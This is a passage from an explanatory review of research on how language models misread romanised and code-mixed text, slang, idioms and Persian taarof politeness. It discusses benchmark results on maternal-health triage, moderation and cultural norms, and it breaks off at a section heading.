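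Other researchers have kept the spelling correct and changed only how words are split, so a model might receive "do" and "ctor" instead of "doctor". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions are surprisingly robust to this. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found average losses of 10 to 24 percent, depending on the model, and the losses differed systematically between languages. Further training on text split in varied ways reduced the losses, even when all of that text was in English.

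*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that native-script and romanised text activate largely different units inside a model, even in Russian, where the model handles both almost equally well. What a model learns from text in one script may therefore not fully carry over to the other.

### Why standard tests miss the problem

Developers are unlikely to notice any of this from the usual benchmarks. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) points out that three well-known multilingual benchmarks contain no romanised text. Training data has a similar gap, because much romanised writing is in private messages and developers who collect text from the web usually discard anything whose language their software can't identify with confidence.

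Even a benchmark with romanised text can be too easy if a machine did the romanising. Benton and colleagues describe a language identification system that was right on 96.0 percent of sentences romanised by a machine, which spelled each word the same way every time, but only 80.4 percent of those romanised by people.

This may be why Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, found no clear difference between native and romanised script. They tested models on factual questions that mixed English with Bengali, Hindi, Marathi or Urdu, using GPT-5.2 to produce the romanised versions. Mixing languages lowered scores in both scripts, by an average of about 11 percent across 16 variants compared with the same questions in English. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on code-mixing, also reports that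 language models handle mixed input poorly or do worse than models fine-tuned for the task.

Automatic scoring can miss failures too. Sharma and colleagues had four models turn English questions and answers into romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, then scored the results with a standard measure of similarity to the English original. When Qwen3.5-35B copied the English instead of writing Telugu, it got a perfect 1.0, while its actual Telugu averaged 0.67. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on this measure, at 0.786 and 0.790. Native speakers rated GPT-5.5 higher, at 10.73 out of 12 compared with 9.30 for Claude Opus 4.8, mainly because it sounded more natural. Only one person judged each language.

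### Messages to a maternal health service

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,153 WhatsApp messages that patients had sent to a maternal health non-profit in India. Of these, 321 were in English. The rest were in Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali, with 1,774 romanised and 1,058 in native script. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 were romanised.

Annotators labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or, if it was too vague to judge, insufficient information. As a check, annotators labelled 200 messages independently. They agreed on 87.1 percent of the romanised messages and 87.9 percent of those in native script, so the two seem to have been about equally easy for people to judge.

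The researchers gave eight models the same instructions and list of emergency symptoms. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sarvam-M, which its developers had optimised for Indian languages. All eight did worst on romanised messages. For the five best models, weighted F1 averaged 1 to 8 points lower on romanised messages than on those in native script, but the gap reached 24 points in individual languages. Qwen3-80B, for example, scored 81.8 on messages in Kannada script and 59.5 on romanised Kannada. None of the eight is a current model, so the gaps may be smaller today.

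The table shows how four of the best models labelled emergencies and non-emergencies, as average percentages of the messages in each group. The consequences in the last column depend on how a service uses the labels.

| Annotators' label | Models' label | Native script | Romanised | Likely cost to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8 | 65.4 | None |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2 | 15.3 | Nobody treats her case as urgent |
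| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9 | 19.4 | Delay while someone asks for details |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4 | 67.4 | None |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8 | 25.2 | Needless questions before she gets an answer |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8 | 7.4 | Alarm, and perhaps a wasted trip to hospital |

The models missed almost the same share of emergencies in both scripts, about a third, which is a more serious problem than the script gap. When the message was romanised, they were less likely to label an emergency as routine and more likely to say they lacked information. That is probably the safer mistake if a nurse replies within minutes. But if the service leaves such messages at the bottom of the queue, a woman who is bleeding may be no better off than if the model had labelled hers routine.

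The biggest change was in ordinary questions. One woman wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asking what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy and spelling "kya" two ways. GPT-4o correctly described this as a general inquiry, but labelled it insufficient information because she mentioned no symptoms. It labelled a similar question in Marathi script and "8month pregnancy tips" in English as non-emergencies. The woman would only wait longer for some advice, but if a service has to follow up a quarter of its routine romanised questions, its nurses will have less time for urgent ones.

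Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this organisation. They multiply the 41 million people the organisation has reached by the share of messages that are romanised (56 percent) and an average performance penalty of 8.6 percent. The estimate is very rough because it assumes one triage decision per person and seems to treat a difference in F1 as an error rate. Many of the extra errors would be needless requests for details rather than missed emergencies.

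### Was it the spelling?

Something other than spelling might explain the gap, since patients who use Latin letters might ask about different things or write more vaguely. To keep the content the same, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 prompts into all six languages, in both scripts. The prompts came from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and physicians had sorted them by urgency. Five models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions. GPT-4o probably spells more consistently than patients do, so this test probably understates the effect.

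The researchers also had GPT-4o convert the patients' romanised messages into native script. This raised Qwen3-80B's weighted F1 from 70.5 to 78.0, close to the 78.2 it scored on messages that patients had typed in native script. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9 to 80.1. Translating the romanised messages into English helped slightly less, with scores of 77.1 for Qwen3-80B and 78.9 for GPT-4o.

Conversion changes the letters but adds no facts about the patient or her community, so these gains are good evidence that spelling caused the errors. Qwen3-80B may have benefited partly from GPT-4o's better grasp of the messages. But GPT-4o also did better after reading its own conversions, so it must have been able to work out more of the words than its first labels suggested. It had left some of its knowledge of spelling unused, much as models do with their knowledge of conventions.

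Next, Khullar and colleagues looked at whether a model had failed to understand a romanised message or had understood it and chosen the wrong label. They recorded the reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote before answering, and used GPT-5.1 to judge whether this reasoning captured what the patient meant. Their instructions to GPT-5.1 include an example of a failure. A woman writes in romanised Punjabi that she is seven months pregnant and can't feel the baby moving, and the model misreads this as a question about a seven-month-old baby.

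Qwen3-32B understood 73 percent of the romanised Hindi messages that it mislabelled, but only 26 percent of the Telugu ones and 19 percent of the Kannada ones. Most of its errors in Hindi therefore arose at the labelling stage, while most of those in Telugu and Kannada arose earlier, when it failed to understand the message.

Some of the gap remained even when the model had apparently understood the message. In 1,527 pairs of HealthBench messages where the judge approved the reasoning in both scripts, weighted F1 was 74.8 for native script and 70.9 for romanised text. Native script scored 11 points higher in Kannada, but romanised text did slightly better in Punjabi. The researchers had told the judge to accept slight distortions of secondary details. In triage, a detail such as how long a fever has lasted can decide the label, so some of this gap may still come from misunderstanding.

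### A second reading for uncertain messages

Models often answered "insufficient information" when they had trouble with a romanised message, so Khullar and colleagues used that answer to decide which messages to retry. The model first labels every message directly, and any "emergency" or "non-emergency" label is final. If it answers "insufficient information", it gets the message again with instructions to rewrite it in clean native script, reason step by step and then choose a label. The table gives the results for romanised messages.

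| Method | GPT-4o: weighted F1 | GPT-4o: emergency recall | Qwen3-80B: weighted F1 | Qwen3-80B: emergency recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct label only | 75.9 | 64.3 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Rewriting and reasoning for every message | 77.7 | 51.7 | 77.1 | 65.3 |
| Rewriting and reasoning for uncertain messages only | 82.5 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 71.5 |

Only 24 percent of messages needed a second reading with GPT-4o, and 16 percent with Qwen3-80B. Giving every message a second reading made GPT-4o miss many more emergencies, although its weighted F1 went up. The second reading combines rewriting with step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the extra misses.

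Routing can't rescue an emergency that the model calls a non-emergency on the first reading, because nobody checks that label. GPT-4o still missed almost a third of the emergencies in romanised messages. (Jagga and colleagues' triage system, which draws on this study, translates every message into English and leaves the decision to fixed rules.)

### Mixed languages in moderation

Models can also be more cautious when moderating mixed-language posts. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) compared 3,017 English posts with versions of the same posts that mixed Tamil and English. A small detector, fine-tuned on English, scored each post for hate from 0 to 1. The system allowed posts below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to a human reviewer. These thresholds had been chosen using other English posts.

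The system's decision changed for 26.5 percent of the posts. The share that went to review rose from 13.8 to 29.7 percent, and the share of harmless posts that the system flagged rose from 6.9 to 10.4 percent. The system sent the English version of "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" to review but flagged the mixed version.

Meanwhile, the share of hateful posts that the system allowed fell from 4.0 to 1.1 percent. The system allowed a post only if the detector gave it a score close to zero, and mixed wording often pushed the score above that threshold. Of the hateful posts it had allowed in English, the system sent 79 percent to review in their mixed form and flagged only 12 percent. A platform that tracked only the share of hateful posts allowed might wrongly conclude that its detector worked better on mixed posts. Harmless posts by people who mix languages would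 also be held for review or flagged more often.

Software generated the mixed posts, and the detector is much smaller than a large language model, so these figures may not apply to current models reading posts that people wrote. Results also varied between detectors. Another changed 60.8 percent of its decisions and wrongly flagged 43.6 percent of the harmless mixed posts.

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried sending a post to review whenever its two versions led to different decisions. This reduced wrongful flags on mixed posts from 10.4 to 4.6 percent, but reviewers then had to read 35.5 percent of posts. A real platform would have only the mixed version, so it would have to translate the post first.

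### Telling spelling from culture

An organisation that compares a model's scores by language can easily mistake a spelling problem for a cultural one. In native script, Qwen3-80B scored almost the same for Hindi (82.0) and Kannada (81.8), but on romanised messages it scored 77.8 for Hindi and 59.5 for Kannada. A clinic that saw only the romanised scores might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't understand how Kannada-speaking women talk about pregnancy.

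The clinic could check by asking someone who reads Kannada to respell a few dozen misread messages in Kannada script and then rerunning the model. If most of the labels come out right, a conversion step should help, at least for messages the model is unsure about. Adding one is much easier than collecting examples of local conventions or finding insiders to explain them, because the clinic doesn't have to learn anything about the community. Conversion won't work for a mixture of English and isiZulu, which is already in its usual script and would need translation or a model with better training in both languages.

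Converting a message to Kannada script, even perfectly, also won't help a model that can't identify why a patient writes "I know the doctor is very busy".

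## Slang, idioms and local senses of words

Correct spelling doesn't help a model if the word wasn't in its training data. A friend in Seoul might text "hokangseu this weekend?" The word blends "hotel" with "vacance", from the French for a holiday, and means a staycation at a hotel. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show how freely Korean speakers build new words from pieces of old ones. A model trained on Korean text from before such a word caught on has to guess what it means.

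A familiar word with a local sense can be harder to catch than a new word, because it doesn't look new. In *The Register Gap*, Achi (2026) points out that "ginger" can mean motivation in Nigerian Pidgin. A student who texts "I need ginger for this exam" is saying they need motivation.

A reader can't work out an idiom's meaning from its individual words. An Australian who writes "the new boss has a kangaroo loose in the top paddock" means that the boss isn't very bright.

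Someone can also know what a phrase means without knowing how people use it. "You don try well well", another of Achi's examples, is Nigerian Pidgin praise for a real effort. It is a sincere compliment when said to a graduate, but a sarcastic complaint when said to a mechanic who has just returned a car, still faulty, for the third time.

A definition would be enough to explain the hotel, ginger and kangaroo examples, but the reader also has to know about the car to understand "You don try well well".

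### Filling in Australian and Indian slang

In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) tested models on 313 Australian slang phrases, including the kangaroo, and 64 Indian ones, such as "prepone", which means to move an event earlier. They took example sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can post a definition, and also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write short scenes for each phrase. Then they removed the phrase and asked seven small models, of at most 8 billion parameters, to fill it in.

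On average, the models supplied the right phrase 2 percent of the time. Telling them that the answer was Australian or Indian slang raised this to 4 percent. When choosing from four phrases, they were right 49 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

The models' scores depended most on whether they had options to choose from, and next on the variety of English. In the multiple-choice test, they averaged 54 percent on Indian slang and 44 percent on Australian. They also did better at completing the Urban Dictionary sentences than the new scenes (7 percent against 2 percent, when told that the answer was slang), possibly because their training data included the Urban Dictionary sentences.

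These low scores are weak evidence of poor comprehension. For the sentence "i'd rather ride on the ____ as opposed to taking the stairs", a model that answers "elevator" has understood the sentence but gets no credit unless that is the exact phrase the researchers removed. The multiple-choice test, by contrast, is too easy because the wrong options were random. For "i just got bitten by a ____", the options were "mossie", "gonski", "ripping" and "munted", and grammar alone rules out the last two.

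Native speakers sorted 120 of the worst answers from one of the better models by type of mistake. In 35 of them, the model had replaced the slang with a literal or general equivalent, such as "pie" for "maggot bag" (a meat pie) or "behemoth" for "absolute unit". A model that made only this kind of mistake could still understand messages well. But 38 answers were incoherent or unrelated to the sentence, such as "34" for "amber fluid" (beer). Half of those 38 came from the Australian sentences on Urban Dictionary.

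### New words, and old words with new senses

Asking models to define a word tests their understanding more directly. Lee and colleagues asked nine models to define 1,785 words that had entered Korean news between 2020 and 2024, and had Gemini score the definitions out of 10 against those of professional lexicographers. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine, averaged 7.5 when given only the word and 8.7 when also given an example of its use. The average for all nine rose from 5.9 to 7.2 with the example.

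The models defined newer words less well, but the decline was smaller when they had an example. Training dates can't fully explain this, because most of the models came out after many of the words did. New words also stay rare for a while, so they may appear only a few times in a model's training data.

The models were much worse at identifying the words that blends and abbreviations came from. On a set of 396, GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 50 out of 100, and linguistics students did better on a sample. A Korean reader can often work out a new blend from its parts, but the models seem to depend more on the surrounding sentence. This is a problem when a message has little context, such as "hokangseu this weekend?"

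These words were also fairly easy to find out about. Lee and colleagues took them from newspapers and left out expressions used by only one group and existing words that had gained a new sense. A chat group's private vocabulary would probably be harder.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) included existing words with new senses. They searched Urban Dictionary's examples for 118 terms that queer communities use, such as "bear", "tea" and "drag". Of the 3,184 sentences that contained one, 58 percent used it in an unrelated sense, so software that only looked for these words would be wrong about most of them.

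In a manual check of 50 definitions for each model and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70 percent right when given only the term, and 100 percent when given an example sentence and told that the term was queer slang. Llama 4 Scout improved from 64 to 90 percent. Both models could define "lesbotorium" when given an example, but not from the term alone.

The improvement probably overstates how much context helps with real messages. Defining "bear" as an animal is reasonable when nobody has mentioned slang. The hand check added both an example sentence and a label identifying the term as queer slang, so it doesn't show how much the sentence contributed, and people don't label their texts that way. Claude had also seen many of the example sentences before, judging by a separate memorisation test. Some definitions with the right core meaning still left out who can use a term without giving offence,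 which matters when a community has reclaimed a slur.

### When an idiom is meant literally

Models that reliably interpret an idiom may also apply its figurative meaning where the words are literal. Someone who texts "Dad kicked the bucket in the hallway, bring towels" is asking for help with a spill, not reporting a death.

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. For each idiom, native speakers wrote a sentence that used it figuratively and, where possible, another that used the same words literally. They also revised short dialogues that GPT-5 had drafted. Models then chose the meaning from four options, so guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the two strongest models,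 with the languages grouped by how much digital text exists in them.

| Languages | GPT-5.2: figurative | GPT-5.2: literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro: figurative | Gemini 2.5 Pro: literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much text (Chinese, Japanese, Russian) | 97.0 | 35.2 | 98.6 | 40.2 |
| Moderate (Indonesian, Vietnamese, Emirati Arabic) | 97.2 | 76.8 | 99.2 | 72.1 |
| Little (12 others, including Yoruba, Tamil and Egyptian Arabic) | 86.7 | 58.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 |

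Part of the gap may come from the test. The question, "What does the phrase mean?", could sound like a request for the dictionary meaning. The researchers also wrote the answer options for the dialogues, and some didn't quite fit the separate sentences, especially in Japanese. But the questions were evidently clear enough for people, since native speakers who answered a sample of them in nine languages averaged 94 percent. The best commercial model for each language averaged 81 percent. In Russian, native speakers scored 99 percent and the best model scored 65.

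When Almheiri and colleagues asked about the idioms without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favored the figurative meanings. Mixtral, an older and much weaker model, showed almost no bias either way. It also had the highest accuracy on literal uses, 64 percent compared with Gemini's 51. Idioms appear mostly in their figurative sense in training text, so a model that has learned them thoroughly may need stronger evidence to interpret them literally.

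### Explaining a phrase, using it and judging its tone

"Don't sell water in the village of water-sellers" is an Egyptian proverb that warns against trying to outsmart experts. *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025; published at EACL 2026) tested 22 models on proverbs and idioms like this. On average, the models chose the correct explanation from two options for 91 percent of English proverbs, 87 percent of Arabic proverbs from 20 varieties of the language, and 76 percent of Egyptian idioms.

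The models usually picked the right explanation of an Arabic proverb, even though they could supply its missing last word only 11 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for English proverbs. This suggests they hadn't simply memorised the Arabic ones. But choosing between two explanations is much easier than producing one. When the models had to explain the Egyptian idioms in their own words, a model judge scored them 2.2 out of 5 on average, and human scores for some of the answers were slightly lower.

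Attia and colleagues also tested whether models could use 150 of the more familiar Egyptian idioms, by asking them which of two idioms belonged in a gap in a sentence. Guessing would give 50 percent in every column of this table.

| Model | Explains the idiom alone | Explains it with a sentence | Chooses the idiom that fits a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.3 | 96.7 | 85.3 |
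| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 96.7 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 93.3 | 98.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Average of 22 models | 78.5 | 89.2 | 64.5 |

The 14-point drop from explaining idioms to using them suggests that models learn what an idiom means before they learn when to use it. But the second test may just have had harder wrong answers, because a native speaker chose them to be plausible, while GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong answers for the first. The idioms also come from a book published in 1949. For an organisation that uses a model only to read messages, the middle column is the relevant one, since idioms in real messages appear in sentences. The last column matters more if the model also drafts replies.

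Even people were less certain about connotation, the feeling a phrase carries. Three Egyptian annotators labelled each phrase positive, negative or neutral, and all three agreed on only 69 percent of the idioms and 53 percent of the proverbs. On the phrases where they agreed, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched their label for 86 percent of idioms and 74 percent of proverbs. When the models judged a written explanation instead of the phrase, their accuracy rose by an average of 22 points for idioms and 18 for proverbs. Much of the difficulty was therefore in knowing what the phrase meant, which a glossary could help with.

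### Does a stronger model read Nigerian English better?

Achi reports that a stronger model may do worse. His framework, designed for a commercial media-monitoring platform, labels each message on nine dimensions, including its register (Standard English, Nigerian English, Pidgin or a mixture), the sentiment of the words alone, the writer's real intent, the risk to an organisation and the action its communications team should take. He wrote and labelled 30 messages, each with a description of the occasion, and tested three models on them. Each model first received only the lists of possible labels, then his written guidance as well. The scores are out of 100.

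| Model | Labels only | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 64.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do better on general tests, and Achi concludes that capability and cultural competence are "decoupled". Thirty messages are too few to support so broad a claim. Flash identified the writer's intention in 26 of them, a result that a model with a true accuracy between about 70 and 95 percent could easily get. Each model also had only one attempt.

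The total score combines reading with other skills. Intention counts for 25 of the 100 points, while risk level and recommended action together count for 30. Two good press officers might disagree about whether a complaint is a medium or a high risk, but here only Achi's opinion counted. The paper breaks the scores down by dimension only for Flash, so GPT-5 may have lost points on risk and action rather than on understanding Nigerians. Flash's biggest gain from the guidance, from 33 to 73 percent on register, may largely reflect learning how Achi distinguishes his four categories.

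In most other studies, though, newer or larger models did better. In the Korean test, GPT-5.4 came first and newer models tended to write better definitions. In the Egyptian test, larger models were clearly better at choosing the idiom that fits. Literal uses of idioms are a better-supported exception, because that test was much larger and the models' preference for figurative meanings could explain the result.

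Achi's messages are more useful for showing what context can do. In ten of them, the writer means the opposite of the literal words, as when someone "praises" the mechanic, and Flash got eight right with the labels alone. But Achi's descriptions made the occasion unusually clear, and he expects lower accuracy on real posts. One message, "Dem don start again", had no description, so the correct answer was that nobody could tell what it meant. A model that reads real messages needs to be able to give that answer.

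### Helping people with new slang

*Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (Ki, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people learn slang. The study recruited 234 fluent English speakers whose first language was Spanish, German or Chinese, and showed them eight recent terms, such as "delulu" and "crash out", in social media posts. One group got no help. Three groups got help from GPT-4.1. One of these got a definition, another got a simpler version of the post, and the third got a short explanation of what the term means and how people use it. The last group got the Merriam-Webster dictionary page.

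The participants then used the term in a message to an imaginary native speaker called Jo. Native speakers in the United States rated the messages. Messages from the group that got explanations scored higher on every measure than messages from the group without help. The dictionary page improved scores on only some measures, perhaps because it was more than four times as long as the explanation.

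But the participants didn't get better at judging other people's messages. When they rated how appropriately two other messages used each term, their ratings differed from native speakers' by an average of 2.2 points on a ten-point scale, and no form of help made a significant difference. Someone can apparently copy a pattern well enough to write one good message without learning when the term is inappropriate, and knowing that is more important for reading messages.

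The participants also couldn't tell when the help was wrong. To "reheat nachos" is to produce a weaker version of an earlier song or album, but GPT-4.1 defined it as warming up food. One participant then told Jo that a late pizza seemed to be "reheated nachos", and the raters gave the message about 1 out of 10. The simplified posts raised people's confidence without reliably improving what they wrote. A nurse or moderator who asks a model about an unfamiliar phrase could be misled in the same way, because the less people know about a phrase, the harder it is for them to check its definition.

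### Why slang dates, and what a glossary can fix

Dilsiz and colleagues describe slang as the language that a particular group uses while it is popular, which makes it temporary by definition. Some terms become popular around an event, such as the release of a new video game mode. Ki and colleagues note that slang also helps people recognise who belongs to their group. Some terms lose this purpose when they spread, because everyone understands them. "Friend of Dorothy" once let gay men in the United States ask about each other's sexuality without being explicit, when gay sex was illegal. The phrase would have been useless or dangerous if the police had known it.

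Models newer than those in these studies will know more slang, but not slang that appeared after their training data ends. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025) found that models did much worse on buzzwords they hadn't seen, even with users' posts to learn from. The example sentences in the Korean study helped more, perhaps because they came from journalists, who write for readers who may not know the word.

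Web search could supply fresher definitions and examples, but only if the model recognizes that it needs them. It might look up "hokangseu" but has no obvious reason to look up "ginger". Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *XCR-Bench* that models were fairly good at filling in a missing culture-specific term in a sentence about British or American life, but notably worse at picking out which words were culture-specific.

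A search also helps only if its results are correct. When Dilsiz and colleagues gathered Australian and Indian slang from Wiktionary and Urban Dictionary, two native speakers rejected 89 percent of the 3,480 phrases as irrelevant or wrong. A word that a group of friends coined last week won't be on any website.

A glossary from the community avoids most of these problems. In *From Utterances to Networks*, Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) used glossaries that Reddit moderators had written for their own forums. On a forum about the novels behind *Game of Thrones*, "book!" before a character's name means the version in the books, not the one on television. They gave small models a comment, the comments before it and a definition, and asked whether the writer was using the term in the glossary's sense. The best model, Gemma 4 E4B, scored an F1 of 93. So a glossary doesn't necessarily make a model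 find slang where there is none, even when the model is small and cheap.

The score fell to 84 when the models had a list of terms to check instead of one. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer input and the models' tendency to add commentary, rather than to trouble with the slang. An organisation could therefore show the model only the entries whose terms appear in the message.

Their comments date from 2018 or earlier, so the test doesn't show what happens when a community's glossary is out of date. Someone has to keep the glossary current. *Designing Transparent AI-Mediated Language Support for Intergenerational Family Communication* (2026) describes a chat system that rephrases young Koreans' slang for their parents, using a short dictionary in the prompt. Two of the researchers removed obsolete and obscure items from that dictionary by hand, and they would have to do it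 again as the slang changed.

Even a current glossary can't supply missing context, such as whether the mechanic had fixed the car.

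## Indirect speech and ritual politeness

In indirect speech, a person says one thing to convey another. A student who texts a flatmate "the bin's full again" is stating a fact, but probably to ask the flatmate to empty it. A language model can interpret the words correctly and still miss the request.

Ritual politeness consists of offers, refusals and compliments that people make because manners require them, without meaning them literally. If a dinner guest says "I'm not hungry" in a community where guests always turn down the first plate, the host takes this as good manners and offers again. If the guest is hungry but dislikes the food, and wants the host to believe him, the same sentence is a lie. An ostensible invitation, which the speaker doesn't intend the other person to accept, isn't a lie, as Isaacs and Clark point out, because the other person is meant to see through it.

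Sarcasm also depends on the listener seeing through the words, but the speaker usually means the opposite of what they say and wants to criticise or mock, as when someone says "great timing" to a friend who is an hour late. Mock politeness uses polite words to convey an impolite meaning. *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026) defines it by a mismatch, either between the polite words and the situation or within the words themselves. In one of its examples, two rivals are in a kitchen with the person they both like. One tells the other to go and sit down, because he is a guest and they must look after their guests. This isn't sarcasm in the usual sense, because he really is a guest, but someone who didn't know about the rivalry would take the remark for hospitality.

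### The taxi driver's offer

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, with the example of an Iranian taxi driver who tells his passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." Taken literally, he is offering the ride for free, and a visitor might thank him and get out. An Iranian passenger would normally recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying, and the driver would then take the money. The exchange lets the driver show generosity and the passenger show respect without changing the fare.

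Taarof includes many set phrases, and Ghaderi (2025), in *How Ta’ārof works*, lists some whose literal meaning is far from the actual one. People say "your place is green" to tell an absent person that they miss them, and "may I be sacrificed for you" to express affection. Ghaderi warns that Westerners may take ritual insistence for insincerity or dishonesty. A phrase list would help a model with "your place is green", which is hard to take literally. It would help less with the driver's offer, because a driver could say the same words and mean them.

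He might mean them, for example, if the passenger were his cousin or if he still refused the money after she had insisted several times. But repeating an offer once or twice proves little. According to CARLA, people extend both genuine and ostensible invitations over several turns. Babai Shishavan (2016), in *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian*, found that the signs Isaacs and Clark identified also appear in ritual Persian refusals, but don't always distinguish these from genuine ones. Some speakers avoid the problem by setting the ritual aside at the start and asking for an honest answer.

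The passenger can find out whether the offer is sincere by insisting on paying. A driver who was being polite will take the money, and one who meant it will keep refusing. A model summarising the driver's message for somebody else can't test the offer, so it has to decide whether to report that the ride is free.

### How the taarof benchmark works

Sadr and colleagues identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural references and wrote scenarios around them. GPT-4 produced two variants of each, for a total of 450, which implies 150 originals (the paper's appendix gives this number, though its main text says 100). Five native speakers reviewed all the scenarios and the replies that the norms call for. The researchers encode each scenario as I = {E, Rᵤ, Rₘ, C, U, Aₑₓₚ}, with these six parts:

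| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E | Where the exchange takes place | An apartment |
| Rᵤ | The user's role | A woman |
| Rₘ | The model's role | Her neighbour |
| C | Background | The neighbour has come to borrow some eggs |
| U | What the user says | "Come in, don't just stand at the door." |
| Aₑₓₚ | What a suitable reply does | Turns the invitation down at first |

The model receives the first five parts and writes the neighbour's next line. Persian manners call for taarof in 70 percent of the scenarios, and in the other 30 percent it would be out of place. When a boss who is getting coffee asks an employee "Do you want some coffee?", the employee should decline at first. When an employee has brought a traditional drink for everyone at a meeting, the CEO should accept a cup, because refusing could seem disrespectful. Both are offers of a drink at work, so a model that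 always declined such offers would get the second scenario wrong.

GPT-4 then judges, yes or no, whether each reply fits, given the scenario and the expected behaviour. It agreed with human labels on 47 of 50 replies (94 percent). With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 84 to 98 percent.

The judge also checks only whether the reply follows the norm. In one scenario, a friend at the cinema offers to buy the popcorn. A model that the researchers had trained on taarof insisted on paying and added "You're a guest in our home". The judge accepted this reply even though the friends were at a cinema.

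### Models and people on taarof

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on Persian text. All date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. Sadr and colleagues also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. One group was heritage speakers, people who learned a language from their family while growing up in a country where most people speak another. The table shows the percentage of suitable replies when the scenarios were in English.

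| Group | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models did about as well as people who had no background in the culture. Their high scores in the last column aren't good evidence that they know when to avoid taarof. Someone who had never heard of it, and who simply accepted offers and spoke plainly, would also do well there. (Native speakers missed almost a fifth of the cases that called for taarof, partly because they didn't all agree with one another.)

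All five models did best on gifts. Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also include turning down a gift at first, so the models may have learned this from text about other communities. They did worst on requests and compliments, where they were often polite but too direct.

In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in someone's gender, GPT-4o's replies were suitable 43.6 percent of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9 percent when the user was a man. Some suitable replies gave bad reasons. In one of these scenarios, GPT-4o insisted on paying for a meal because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal", but the norm is to insist on paying whoever the friend is. Some of the non-Iranian participants gave the same kind of reason.

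### Asking in Persian

When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those that called for taarof rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. The models had the same training in both tests, so they had learned more about taarof than their English replies suggested. This is another case in which models need a cue to use what they have learned. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) suggests that models do badly on taarof because most of their training text is in other languages, which may well limit their scores but can't explain the gains from translation.

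Naming a country is not always a useful cue. Mentioning Japan changed GPT-4o's answer about pumpkins, but removing "in Iran" from the English taarof scenarios made little difference to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek V3. This may be because taarof depends so much on set phrases. In Persian text, an offer often comes just before a ritual refusal, while in English text it more often comes before "thank you". If so, an organisation that translates Persian messages into English before a model reads them may be removing the most useful cue.

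Persian speakers can use a grammatical mismatch to show respect, and add a second one to show closeness at the same time. *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 produced the first mismatch but not the second.

### Polite replies that break the norm

Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that rates how polite a text is. It rated 84.5 percent of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent did what Persian manners called for, so at least 42.8 percent were rated polite despite being wrong by Persian standards. When a co-worker offered to share lunch, for example, Llama 3 wrote "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some."

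That reply is worded correctly but mistakenly accepts at the first offer, which a program that looks for courteous phrases won't detect. A company that used such a score to check its chatbot's replies to Iranian customers would think the chatbot was doing well.

### Teaching a model taarof

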